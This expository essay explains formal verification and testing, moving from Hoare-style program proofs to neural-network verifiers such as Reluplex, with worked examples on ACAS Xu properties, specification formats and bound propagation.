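# Verifying neural networks: formal proof, testing and the place of human-written requirements

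## What verification is, and what changed when programs began to be learned

Verification means checking a system against stated requirements. Engineers do this by testing, where they run the system on chosen cases, or by proof, where they deduce from the system's text that it meets the requirements in every case. For most of the history of computing, the system was a program that people wrote line by line, with a purpose in mind for each line. A neural network instead gets its behaviour from examples, and nobody writes the steps by which it turns an input into an output. Engineers now use neural networks in cars and medical devices, where a wrong output can injure someone, so they still need a way to check them.

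### The vocabulary, on a small program

Suppose a farm shop wants a program to help pack eggs. The requirement, a statement in ordinary words of what the program must do, might be to report how many boxes of y eggs the shop can fill from x eggs, and how many eggs remain. This is division with a remainder, which Hoare (1969) used as his example in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*. His program divides by repeated subtraction. It sets the remainder r to x and the quotient q to 0. Then, as long as r is at least y, it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q.

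A specification is a requirement precise enough for a machine to check. Hoare's requires both x = r + y·q and r < y when the program stops. For the shop, this means that no egg has gone missing and the leftovers would not fill another box. A tester would run the program on 17 eggs and boxes of 6, get 2 boxes with 5 eggs over, and confirm both conditions, since 17 = 5 + 6·2 and 5 < 6. The tester would then try other pairs, but however many passed, the program could still fail on an untried one.

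A proof covers all of them at once. Before the first subtraction, r equals x and q is 0, so x = r + y·q holds. Each pass of the loop changes r to r − y and q to q + 1. Since (r − y) + y·(q + 1) = r + y·q, the equation still holds after each pass, and therefore after any number of passes. The loop stops only when r < y, which is the second clause.

If y = 0, the program keeps subtracting zero and never finishes. Hoare's proof still holds, because his notation P{Q}R claims only that if P is true before program Q starts, and Q finishes, then R is true when it does. Proving that a program finishes requires a separate argument. *Assigning Meanings to Programs* (Floyd, 1967) had already given the method, which is to find a quantity that every step makes smaller and that cannot shrink indefinitely. Here r is such a quantity as long as y is at least 1. Trying to prove that the program finishes therefore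 reveals a requirement the shop forgot to state, that a box holds at least one egg.

A proof that the program meets its specification would not reveal a mistake in the specification itself. If the shop wanted to know how many boxes to order, including the half-empty last one, the program would meet its specification and still give the wrong number. Checking that the requirements describe what people want is called validation, and it means going back to the shop.

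### Program proofs and their critics

Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, counts three founding papers on program proof, one by Alan Turing in 1949 and later ones by Floyd and Hoare. Floyd attached a proposition to each connection in a program's flowchart and showed, for each command, that if the proposition on the way in is true, so is the one on the way out. Values that make the first true and the second false are a counterexample. Floyd also saw that the programmer need only write one proposition at each entrance and one in each innermost loop. A "verifying program" could fill in the rest and attempt the proof mechanically.

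The motive was partly money. Hoare wrote that testing often took more than half the time spent on a programming project, and that finding and removing errors made up two thirds of the cost or more if machine time was priced realistically. He conceded that proving programs correct would be hard even for very good programmers and might suit only simple designs. Model checking, which arrived in the early 1980s, removed some of this labour. In its basic form, it uses a program to explore every state that a system can reach. The program either finds no state that breaks the stated property or returns a run that leads to one.

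By then, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) had famously argued, in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, that program verification was bound to fail. Their main argument was that nobody would have a reason to believe a program proof. Mathematicians trust a theorem because colleagues read the proof, retell it, generalise it and use it, and find errors on the way. Nobody would do this for thousands of lines of shallow algebra. They also thought a fully automatic verifier was out of the question. Even if one existed and printed VERIFIED, they argued, a programmer would learn only that the program matched its specification, not how safe or dependable it was, within what limits it worked, or what happened beyond them.

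They also raised what they called a logical objection. The requirement is informal and the program is formal, so getting from one to the other involves an informal step that no proof covers. This step is long for real specifications. The payroll of the French National Railroad, for example, needed more than 3,000 pay rates.

The forecast about automation has failed. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) reports more than a dozen verifiers for neural networks alone. A verifier is a program that tries to prove a property or find a counterexample, and developers of these tools have had a yearly competition since 2020. The argument about belief is now much weaker, because people can scrutinise one widely used tool instead of every proof it produces. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport replied at the time, in a *Letter to the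 Editor*, that De Millo and his co-authors had made excellent observations but drawn some wrong conclusions from them, partly because they compared sensible engineering with the most naive version of verification. More proving power does not, however, shorten the informal step.

### How chip makers verify

Chip engineers had a commercial reason to find a method between full proof and a few hand-picked tests. They settled on coverage-driven verification, the closest ancestor of today's methods for testing driving systems. Yoav Hollander of Foretellix, a company that makes verification tools for such systems, described it in *Verification, coverage and maximization* (2016). In his view, proof can work in some very limited cases, but most complex systems need a great many automated runs, and randomness is the easiest way to make the runs differ.

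The egg program shows how it works. Engineers write constraints that define the legal inputs, here that x is a whole number from 0 to some maximum and y is at least 1. They also write checks, here Hoare's two clauses, and coverage goals, which are the situations that the tests must exercise before the job is finished: fewer eggs than one box holds, an exact fit, boxes that hold one egg, and the largest x that the machine can store. A generator then draws random inputs within the constraints, the checks run on each result, and a tool counts how often the runs reach each goal. If a goal stays at zero, an engineer adjusts the constraints to steer the generator towards it.

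Verification still takes about half of the effort in chip development, according to survey figures for 2022 in Siemens' *Calling All Engines Faster Coverage Closure* (2024). That is close to what Hoare reported for software in 1969. *Reducing Manual Effort and Achieving Better Chip Verification Coverage* (Reddy, 2024) explains that teams combine several measures, including code coverage (which parts of the design the tests have run) and functional coverage (which situations on a list written by the team have occurred). In one project that Synopsys describes, the designs had more than 100 million coverage targets. Fixed connections in each copy of a circuit block made many of the targets impossible to reach, so engineers had to work out a separate list of exclusions for every copy, and some important bugs were found late. Synopsys sells a remedy and so has an interest in the story, but the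 project shows a typical division of work, in which the machine writes the tests and people decide what they should check.

### A program that nobody wrote

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers, called weights and biases. Its units, or neurons, are arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies every input by a weight, adds the products and a bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum z. In the networks that verifiers handle, this function is most often ReLU, max(0, z), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. For example, a unit with weights 2 and −1 and bias 0.5 gets a sum of 5.5 from inputs 3 and 1, and outputs 5.5. From inputs 1 and 4 it gets −1.5, so it outputs 0. The outputs go on to the next layer, and the last layer gives the answer, such as a steering angle or a score for each of the ten digits.

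The weights come from training. Developers collect inputs together with the outputs they want. A training program runs the network on these examples, measures the total error, adjusts all the weights and biases slightly to reduce it, and repeats. This procedure uses examples but no requirements. This explains the common view, as Cordeiro and colleagues put it, that networks are programs that emerge from data without direct human guidance on how to do the computation.

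An inspector can go through a hand-written program and ask which requirement each line serves, as aviation's software rules demand. In the egg program, the instruction "subtract y from r" is there so that the remainder ends up smaller than a box, and if it were deleted, anyone could name the clause that fails. A neural network can't be inspected this way, because no weight corresponds to a requirement. Each weight affects the answers to a vast number of different inputs, and each answer depends on a great many weights. Hidden units (those between input and output) don't usually stand for any clear logical entity either, a difficulty that Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* had pointed out by the mid-1990s.

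A simple layered network is in one respect easier to prove things about than Hoare's program. It has no loop, so it always finishes, and each step is plain arithmetic. But Floyd's method requires propositions attached to the connections between a program's steps, and nobody can say what the intermediate steps of a network are supposed to compute. The remaining option is to state a property of the whole network in terms of its inputs and outputs only, and have a computer work through the steps in between.

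### The first proofs about networks

Thrun did this for a network that predicted the position of a robot arm's tip from the angles of its joints. Some joint positions would drive the arm into the table it stood on. He wanted to prove rules of the form "if the angles lie within these ranges, the position is safe". His technique, validity-interval analysis, gives every unit in the network an interval in which its value must lie. To prove a rule, Thrun assumed that the inputs lay in the stated ranges but the output was unsafe. He then tightened the intervals layer by layer, forwards and backwards, using linear programming, a standard way to find the largest and smallest values that a set of linear constraints allows. If the constraints contradict each other, no such input exists, so the rule holds for every point in its ranges.

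Some rules were very general. One set only upper limits on two joint angles and covered 17.1% of all joint positions. The rest of the space was harder to cover. On average, the first 100 rules covered 47.8% of the space, the first 1,000 covered 61.6%, and 10,000 still covered only 84.4%, because the boundary between safe and unsafe positions curves near the table and each rule there could cover only a tiny region. The method could also miss true rules because it treated each layer separately, which left the intervals wider than necessary. The rules describe the network, so they hold for the arm itself only as far as the network predicts the arm correctly.

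In *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (2010), Pulina and Tacchella started with a requirement for a similar network. The network had three hidden neurons and predicted one coordinate of the tip of an industrial arm from six joint angles. It was trained on 141 examples, all with the tip within 0.35 m of the centre. The requirement was that the predicted coordinate stay within given limits for every allowed input.

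Their neurons used a smooth S-shaped curve, the logistic function, which was too hard for solvers at the time to reason about exactly. So the method covers the curve with a row of boxes of width p. The curve's slope never exceeds 1/4, so boxes of height p/4 are tall enough to contain it. A solver then looks for an input that takes the boxed version of the network outside the limits. If there is none, the real network also stays within the limits, because all its values lie inside the boxes. The method is therefore sound, meaning that it never reports a false property as proved. If the solver does find such an input, the program runs the real network on it to check whether the violation is real. If it isn't, the boxes were too coarse, and the program makes p smaller and tries again.

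The network seemed good, with a typical error of 2.4 cm, but the program found inputs that took its output beyond the 0.35 m limit its makers wanted, and even beyond 0.55 m. The tightest limits the program could prove were ±0.575 m, about 64% wider than intended. The network made large errors at particular points despite its low average error, which is the best argument in the paper for attempting proofs. But the solver slowed sharply as p fell, which was a bad sign. In one easy case, with three hidden neurons, cutting p from 0.5 to 0.05 raised the solver's time from 0.13 seconds to 30 seconds, and cutting it to 0.005 raised the time to about 27 hours.

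Pulina and Tacchella also used false alarms as training examples. They added two, one after the other, with the correct answers from a simulator, and retrained the network each time. The provable limits shrank to ±0.355 m. But they noticed that after retraining with a single extra example, they sometimes could no longer prove limits they had proved before. De Millo and colleagues had made the same complaint about ordinary software, where changing one line can invalidate a proof.

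They believed this was the first formal verification of a machine-learning technique of this kind, and a survey, *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (2018), also dates the field from their paper. Thrun had proved input-output rules about a trained network long before, but his aim was to make networks readable, while they began with a limit that the network had to respect. Their proof was sound, but it is doubtful that the limit needed one. *Thoughts on “An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks”* (2016), a commentary on the paper, objects that one extra step of ordinary code could clamp the output to the permitted range, and that the arm's position can be calculated from the joint angles by adding vectors, without any learning.

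### The parts of the work, and a question about them

There is no such shortcut for a self-driving car, and most of the checking has to come from test runs. In 2017 Hollander listed the parts of that work in Foretellix's *Where Machine Learning meets rule-based verification*: specification, defining and generating tests, monitoring, checking, and collecting coverage. Most of these are trivial for the egg program, where monitoring means reading two numbers off a screen. Hollander's example was a car overtaking another car. Somebody has to specify what a proper overtake is, and a generator has to produce many different ones. A monitor has to detect from the recorded movements that an overtake took place. A checker, which testers also call an oracle, has to decide whether the car took undue risks or was too timid, and the coverage records have to show which kinds of overtake the runs included.

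Several of these tasks are poorly suited to hand-written rules. "An overtake" and "undue risk" are hard to define precisely, but a network trained on labelled examples might learn to recognise both. Hollander also saw the history of machine learning as a series of defeats for rule-based methods. That is one practitioner's view, and he still expected human-written requirements to survive. But it led him to ask how much of the verification of such systems machine learning could eventually do, and whether any part would always need human-written rules.

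## Writing requirements that a neural network can be checked against

A verifier can only check what somebody has written down. For a neural network, that is usually a property, and Cordeiro and colleagues give the form that verifiers typically expect:

for all x, P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x)).

Here x is the list of numbers that goes into the network f, P is a condition on x, Q is a condition on the output f(x), and the arrow means "implies". Both conditions are usually linear, meaning they limit single numbers or weighted sums of them. A counterexample is an x that meets P while f(x) breaks Q. All of this assumes that people can write P and Q, which nobody knows how to do for some networks.

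### An aircraft property, from English to numbers

The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. It tracks another aircraft, the intruder, and gives the drone, or ownship, one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one is 3. Developers had stored the advisories in a lookup table, but it took more than 2 GB of memory, a lot for certified aircraft hardware. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a set of neural networks that replace the table and need less than 3 MB.

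Seven quantities describe an encounter: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The designers split the time into nine intervals. As *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) explains, the nine intervals and five possible previous advisories make 45 combinations, each with its own network. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs and scores every advisory, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

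Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, who count nine, the engineers who designed the collision-avoidance software wrote them. The third says that if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the ownship, the network will not advise clear of conflict. To turn this into a formula, somebody has to decide what "directly ahead" and "moving towards" mean in numbers. In the formal version, P consists of these ranges:

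- The distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet.
- The direction to the intruder is within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead.
- The intruder's heading, relative to the ownship's, is at least 3.10 radians, where π (about 3.14) means exactly head-on.
- The ownship flies at 980 feet per second or more.
- The intruder flies at 960 feet per second or more.

Q is the condition that the score for clear of conflict is not the lowest of the five. A counterexample would be an encounter within these ranges in which clear of conflict scores no higher than any of the four turns. Katz and colleagues found none in the 42 networks they checked.

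The formula covers far fewer encounters than the English sentence suggests. Two aircraft at these speeds approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they would cover the distance between them in less than a second. P excludes slower head-on encounters, where a turn could still help, so a proof of this property doesn't apply to them. The heading also runs from −π to π, so an intruder pointing slightly to one side of head-on meets the condition, but one pointing equally far to the other side does not.

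Another of the ten turned out to be a bad requirement. It required that the "clear of conflict" advisory never get the worst score when the intruder is far away and much slower. This was false for 35 of the 36 networks that Katz and colleagues tried. But the networks' behaviour was eventually judged acceptable, because they are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is distant. The attempt at a proof therefore served as validation, since it showed that the property didn't describe what people wanted.

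Requirements are relatively easy to write for ACAS Xu because each network has only five inputs, all with a physical meaning, and its engineers already knew what good advice looked like.

### What the main kinds of property leave unsaid

The ACAS Xu example is an if-then property, with ranges for the inputs and a condition on the outputs. Such a property can express knowledge about the task, but it does not constrain the network outside those ranges. Covering more inputs requires more properties, and an expert has to choose the numbers for each one.

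Local robustness needs much less. It takes one known input x and requires the answer to stay the same for every slightly different input x′:

for all x′, if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, then f(x′) = f(x).

The bars measure the size of the change, often as the largest change to any single pixel, and ε is the maximum size allowed. One image benchmark in the yearly verifier competition sets ε to 1/255, a single step on the usual brightness scale (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The formula does not require the answer to be right, so a network that labels every picture "cat" counts as perfectly robust. For this reason, people normally also check that f(x) is the correct label.

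A classifier that can give more than one answer cannot have this kind of robustness everywhere. It has to switch answers somewhere, and two inputs on either side of that boundary can be arbitrarily close together. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a compromise called confidence-based robustness, which tolerates such changes only near the boundary.

Monotonicity means that if one input goes up and the rest stay the same, the output must not go down. Ladner and colleagues give the example of networks that help a database estimate how many records a query will return, where a larger input should produce a larger estimate. A benchmark from Collins Aerospace, for a network that predicts the remaining life of an aircraft component, combines monotonicity with robustness and if-then properties. Monotonicity does not restrict the size of the output, so a network can pass even if its estimates are all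 a thousand times too high or it always gives the same number.

The last common kind of requirement compares the network with a reference g. It requires |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ δ for every allowed input, where δ is the largest acceptable difference. The reference might be the same network before retraining, or before engineers stored its weights with fewer digits. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five inputs between 0 and 1 and a δ of 0.125. A network that meets this requirement stays close to the reference even where the reference is wrong, and a network fails if it corrects an output by more than δ. For ACAS Xu, the lookup table would be an obvious reference, but Katz and colleagues report that the networks can sometimes do better than the table because they give smooth answers where the table has steps.

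### Why most properties are about robustness

By my reckoning of effort, these kinds are far from equal, and the field has mostly taken the cheapest.

Writing a local robustness property requires a labelled example and a value for ε, but no knowledge of the task. A script can write a thousand of these properties from randomly chosen pictures, whereas each ACAS Xu property needed someone who understood aircraft. Alberti and colleagues add that for images and text, writing down what the network should do is often impractical or even impossible, while robustness is still well defined. At least half of the 24 benchmarks in the competition's 2026 main track test some form of robustness, meaning whether an answer stays the same near a known example.

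These properties rarely cover the changes that would worry a driver or a pilot. One benchmark does model a physical change, the movement of a camera through a room, but the movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees.

### No formula for a pedestrian

Suppose a car's camera network must report every pedestrian. The output condition Q is easy to write. It requires the score for "pedestrian" to be the highest. The input condition P would have to be a condition on pixel values that holds exactly when the picture shows a pedestrian. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and a pedestrian who takes a step or puts on a coat changes thousands of them. Anyone who could write P would already have a program that detects pedestrians, so they wouldn't need the network.

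P should also exclude pictures that no camera would take, since most combinations of pixel values are just noise. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that the inputs a network will receive in use are usually a small part of all possible inputs, and that this part usually has no precise mathematical definition. Some teams avoid the problem by putting an image-generating network in front of the one they are checking, so that P can refer to distances instead of pixels. Others have looked for a substitute for P.

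**Labelled data.** The most common substitute for a written requirement is to require the network to give each training example's label throughout a small region around that example. If each region allows pixels to change by at most one brightness step, a new photograph of a pedestrian will almost certainly fall outside all the regions, and the proofs won't cover it.

*DeepSafe* (2017) used the data to choose larger regions. It grouped labelled inputs into clusters and required the network to give every input in a cluster that cluster's label. On one ACAS Xu network, a verifier examined the 40 densest clusters and found counterexamples in six. Experts on the system dismissed these counterexamples as small-range or borderline cases of little importance. The clustering had therefore produced requirements that the experts did not hold, which can happen whenever an algorithm decides which inputs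 should share a label.

A benchmark called safeNLP does something similar for text. It takes sentences and versions of them reworded without changing their meaning, partly using a language model, and converts them all into lists of 30 numbers. The network must give the same answer for every point in the smallest box that contains these lists. This requirement reflects meaning better than a pixel limit does. However, the box also contains points that match none of the sentences, and nobody has checked what, if anything, those points mean.

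**Human perception.** Rick Salay, Krzysztof Czarnecki and colleagues have proposed deriving requirements from what people can see. If a change to a picture doesn't affect a person's answer, it shouldn't affect the network's. Experiments with volunteers can show how far one can blur or darken a picture before people stop recognising its contents. The tolerance then has an experimental basis, which a round value of ε lacks. The method still needs a labelled picture to start from, and it covers only changes that engineers know how to simulate. It also sets no requirement for cases where people fail, such as a pedestrian on an unlit road whom a driver would miss but a car should detect.

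Requirements can be drawn from the network's own activations. Each ReLU unit is either on (positive output) or off (zero). *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes a method that finds on/off patterns associated with a particular answer, then uses a verifier to try to prove that every input with that pattern gets that answer. For one ACAS Xu network, learning the patterns took 4.5 minutes in total. The method then converted some of the patterns into ranges for the five inputs, which revealed properties that were new to the domain experts, who confirmed them. In 2023, Geng and colleagues proposed using such activation patterns as the specification instead of regions around data points.

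Of the three substitutes, this one leaves most of the writing to a machine, but it is partly circular because a mined property records what the network already does. If the network has learned to ignore pedestrians in dark clothing, mining can produce a true and provable rule describing that behavior. The rule becomes a requirement only when somebody who knows the task reads it and agrees, as the experts did for ACAS Xu. They could assess those rules because the ranges were about distances, angles and speeds. An on/off pattern in a camera network can't be translated into such quantities, so a reviewer would have little to judge.

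### From metres to the numbers a network reads

Even when people can state a requirement in physical terms, the network usually works with different numbers. Developers rescale inputs before training because networks learn best from values of similar size, and this often happens outside the network, in ordinary code that the verifier doesn't analyse. Somebody therefore has to reliably connect a requirement written in metres, for example, to the rescaled numbers the verifier uses. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, in *Vehicle*, call this difficulty the embedding gap.

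One example is a car on a straight road 6 metres wide, in a changing crosswind. A network receives the current and previous sensor readings of the car's distance from the centre line, a and b, and outputs a change in sideways velocity, y. The requirement for keeping the car on the road is that y + 2a − b must lie between −1.25 and 1.25 whenever a and b are both between −3.25 and 3.25 metres. The 3.25 is half the road's width plus the largest sensor error, 0.25.

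The network, however, reads values between 0 and 1, which stand for −4 to 4 metres. A reading of a metres becomes x₀ = (a + 4)/8, and b becomes x₁ in the same way. The limits of ±3.25 metres turn into 0.09375 and 0.90625. Substituting a = 8x₀ − 4 and b = 8x₁ − 4 changes y + 2a − b into y + 16x₀ − 8x₁ − 4. A counterexample on the low side, where the sum is −1.25 or less, therefore satisfies

16x₀ − 8x₁ + y ≤ 2.75.

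On the high side, the same expression is at least 5.25. The verifier receives these two conditions and the input limits. An expert on road vehicles could check the version in metres, but would not know what 2.75 refers to. A mistake in the algebra would cause the verifier to prove something else without warning.

Vehicle is a language for writing the requirement once, in metres, together with the rescaling rule. Its compiler uses the rule to convert the requirement into queries for the verifier. It also translates the requirement into a training objective and into a form that a proof assistant can use in a proof about the whole car. Without such a tool, engineers would write the requirement three times and trust that the versions agree.

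Alberti and colleagues' platform, CAISAR, has a similar high-level language and can pass one specification to nine verification tools. When a verifier doesn't support part of a specification, CAISAR builds that part into the network as extra calculation steps. For example, to compare two networks, a user can join them into one larger network that outputs their difference and use an ordinary verifier to prove limits on that output.

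Besides units, the gap also comes from inputs that can take only certain values. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of an input that can only be "yes" or "no", encoded as 0 or 1. Listing the permitted values separately makes verification take much more computation as such inputs become more complex, so people usually allow every value from 0 to 1. The verifier may then report a counterexample at 0.97, which is neither yes nor no.

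### The common format and its second version

Verifiers share a lower-level format, VNN-LIB, which the competition uses. The network is stored in a separate file in ONNX, a standard format for trained networks. A VNN-LIB file describes the counterexample, so its writer has to negate the requirement, as in the car example. The first version suited local robustness but was clumsy even for that. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, the one-line robustness formula for small pictures of digits grows to a couple of thousand lines in this format.

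Version 1.0 assumed one network with one input and one output, so it could not directly express monotonicity in general, which compares two runs of the same network, or the equivalence of two networks. People worked around its limits by changing the network. One team building a competition benchmark wanted to compare the output of an aircraft-taxiing controller with a linear function of its input, so they added connections that carried the input through to the output. Another team needed sines and cosines to state the constraints of a power grid and built them into the network.

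Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, object to such merging because the verifier then examines a different file from the one that runs in the product. They also list a more basic fault, which is that version 1.0 never defined its own grammar, and verifiers came to accept incompatible variants of it.

The new version has a formal grammar and defines exactly what each query means. A file can declare several networks, each with several inputs and outputs. To express monotonicity, a user declares a network and a second copy marked as equal to it, then asks for two inputs where the first is smaller but gives the larger output. Another marker is for networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining. Users can also refer to values inside a network, which they need to do to express mined activation patterns.

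Each input and output now has a numeric type. Many verifiers calculate with exact real numbers, while networks run on rounded ones, so a proof that holds for exact numbers may fail for the network as it runs. An author who accepts that risk must explicitly choose the type "real".

Ladner and colleagues list nonlinear operations among the additions, while Roy and colleagues write that the arithmetic is the same as before. Both can be right in practice because, without a grammar, each tool's developers chose what it would accept. The new grammar allows variables to be multiplied together but has no sine or cosine, so the power-grid team would still need its workaround.

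Version 2.0 was adopted quickly. All 24 benchmarks in the main track of the 2026 competition came in both versions, and four of the six in the second track came only in the new one. Those four cover a nonlinear cruise-control problem, a network with several kinds of input, and monotonicity and same-structure comparisons on ACAS Xu. The tools handled most of the new files and fell back to version 1.0 when a file used a construct they didn't support. The organisers want to drop the old format next year. So far, though, the four benchmarks supply only 200 of the competition's 3,618 problems, or about 6%, and the rest are also available in the old format.

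## How a property of a neural network is proved

A verifier computes bounds on a network's output that hold for a whole set of inputs at once. It can't test the inputs one at a time, because even a network with two input variables has infinitely many possible inputs. If the bounds are too loose to settle the property, the verifier divides the set and computes new bounds for each part. A network with two hidden neurons is enough to show how this works.

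### Limits on a two-neuron network

The inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1. The hidden neurons compute the sums z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the output is

y = ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂).

The property to prove is y ≤ 2.5. For x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, both sums are 1 and y is 2. Other trial inputs don't give a y above 2 either.

The simplest form of bound propagation computes an interval for each value from the intervals of the values that feed it. Two numbers between −1 and 1 have a sum and a difference between −2 and 2, so z₁ and z₂ both lie in that range. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so each neuron's output lies between 0 and 2, and adding the two gives y ≤ 4. This bound is true but too weak, because it allows z₁ and z₂ to reach 2 together. No input produces that combination, since z₁ reaches 2 only if x₂ = 1 and z₂ only if x₂ = −1.

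Linear bound propagation avoids this by carrying formulas in x₁ and x₂ instead of plain ranges. ReLU has a bend at zero, so no straight line matches it, but a line can lie above it. Between −2 and 2, the lowest such line runs from 0 at z = −2 to 2 at z = 2, so ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 2)/2. Applying this to both neurons gives

y ≤ (z₁ + 2)/2 + (z₂ + 2)/2
= (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 + (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2
= x₁ + 2
≤ 3.

Here x₂ cancels out, which is the information the intervals lost, but 3 is still more than 2.5. The remaining error comes from the lines, which are furthest from ReLU at z = 0, where they give 1 instead of 0.

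If the sign of z is known, there is no need for an approximation, because ReLU(z) is then either z itself or zero. So the verifier splits the inputs by the sign of z₁ and bounds y again in each part:

| Branch | Bound on y | Largest value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ < 0 | (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 | 2 | proved |
| z₁ ≥ 0 | x₁ + x₂ + (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1 | 3 | split on z₂ |
| z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ < 0 | x₁ + x₂ | 2 | proved |
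| z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≥ 0 | (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁ | 2 | proved |

Every input belongs to one of the three branches marked "proved", and y is at most 2 in each, so the property holds. This method is called branch and bound. The two signs have four combinations, but the verifier did not need to check the one where both are negative separately, because the bound for z₁ < 0 already covered it.

A verifier can also split the input region into smaller boxes. Linear bounds give y ≤ 4/3 for x₁ ≤ 0 and y ≤ 8/3 for x₁ ≥ 0. Splitting the second half at x₂ = 0 lowers the bound on both of its pieces to exactly 2.5, just enough to prove the property. This works well with few inputs, and *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on proofs about controllers, describes processing tens of thousands of such boxes at once on a graphics processor. It is infeasible with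 many inputs, because halving each of 30 inputs once makes about a billion boxes. Halving can also go on forever. Splitting on signs proves y ≤ 2 exactly, but repeated halving would always leave a small box in the corner at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1 with a bound slightly above 2.

### What each answer entitles one to claim

Interval and linear bounds are sound but incomplete. They often fail to prove a true property, and the verifier then returns "unknown". With the bound y ≤ 3, for example, it returns "unknown" for both y ≤ 2.5, which is true, and y ≤ 1.5, which is false. An "unknown" result is therefore not evidence for or against the network.

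Branch and bound on signs can be complete for ReLU networks. The network has finitely many neurons to split, and once all their signs are fixed, it is a linear function in each branch, so linear programming can settle each branch exactly. This guarantee assumes unlimited time, and if a complete verifier times out, the user learns no more than from an "unknown" result.

A counterexample requires the least trust in the verifier, because anyone can check it by running the network. The input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 refutes y ≤ 1.5 regardless of how the verifier found it. Many tools look for a counterexample before attempting a proof. One is SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant in the 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues describe. It first adjusts inputs step by step in the direction that brings the output closest to a violation. If this finds no counterexample, it computes linear bounds, and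 if those don't prove the property, it returns "unknown". A counterexample shows that the network violates the property, but the mistake may be in the property, as it was for one of the ACAS Xu properties.

Calling a property "proved" means claiming that it holds for every input that meets its input condition, but for no others. The claim depends on the method used and on the verifier's code and arithmetic being correct. SobolBox, a competition entrant, estimates output limits by sampling and optimisation, and its developer describes its positive answers as high-confidence but unsound. The tool NNV has a mode for larger networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees. Readers of a verification report should check what kind of method a claim of "proved" is based on.

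### Why no known method is always fast

If the bounds leave the signs of k neurons undecided, there are up to 2^k on/off patterns to consider, or 4 for the small network. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, which would allow about 2 × 10^90 patterns if all were undecided.

Nobody has found a general way to avoid this growth, and there is good reason to think nobody will, because Katz and colleagues showed that the problem is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions can be checked quickly, and a problem in NP is NP-complete if a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for all the others. Decades of work have produced no fast method for any NP-complete problem.

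The proof turns a known NP-complete puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to make each letter true or false so that every clause holds. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can test this clause:

1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + (1 − c))).

The result is 0 if all three parts of the clause fail and 1 otherwise. The network adds the results for all n clauses, so its output reaches n only if the input solves the puzzle. A verifier that could always quickly prove or refute "the output stays below n" would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

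One more condition must restrict the inputs to 0 or 1, since a network also accepts values in between. The expression Katz and colleagues give for this also allows 0.5. The condition ReLU(a − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − a) = 0.5 fixes this, because its left side is the distance between a and 0.5. The other half of the claim, that a counterexample is quick to check, also needed a repair, since checking is quick only if the numbers in the counterexample are not too long. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) supplied the missing bound on their length. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) shows that the problem is already hard with one layer and simple specifications.

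These worst-case results make it very unlikely that any verifier will be fast on every network, but they don't predict how long a particular proof will take. That depends mostly on how many signs the bounds leave undecided and how many of those the verifier has to split.

### Exact search

Reluplex, the method of Katz and colleagues, postpones splitting for as long as possible. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear constraints that starts from trial values and repairs violated constraints one after another. Reluplex represents each neuron as two variables, one for its input sum and one for its output, and temporarily allows the output to differ from the value the activation function would give for that sum.

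A simplified search for y = 2.5 on the small network might start by setting the two neurons' outputs to 2 and 0.5. An output of 2 from the first neuron requires x₁ = x₂ = 1, but then z₂ is 0 and the second neuron's output is wrong. Lowering x₂ to 0.5 repairs the second neuron but reduces z₁ to 1.5, so the first is wrong again. Since no input gives 2.5, the repairs cannot succeed. In the experiments, Reluplex split on a neuron's sign after repairing that neuron five times. After each split it tightens the limits on the other variables, which often decides further signs without splitting. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the neurons settled all the rest. If a contradiction arises at the eighth nested split but was caused by the fifth, the program undoes the last three splits together.

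This let Reluplex solve all eight simple test properties of ACAS Xu networks, the slowest in 93 seconds. With a limit of four hours per property, two general-purpose logic solvers solved none, two others solved two each, and Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, solved three. Reluplex took 7.8 hours to check the property about an intruder straight ahead on 42 networks, or about 11 minutes each. It used about 1,240 splits per network, a tiny fraction of the number of possible patterns.

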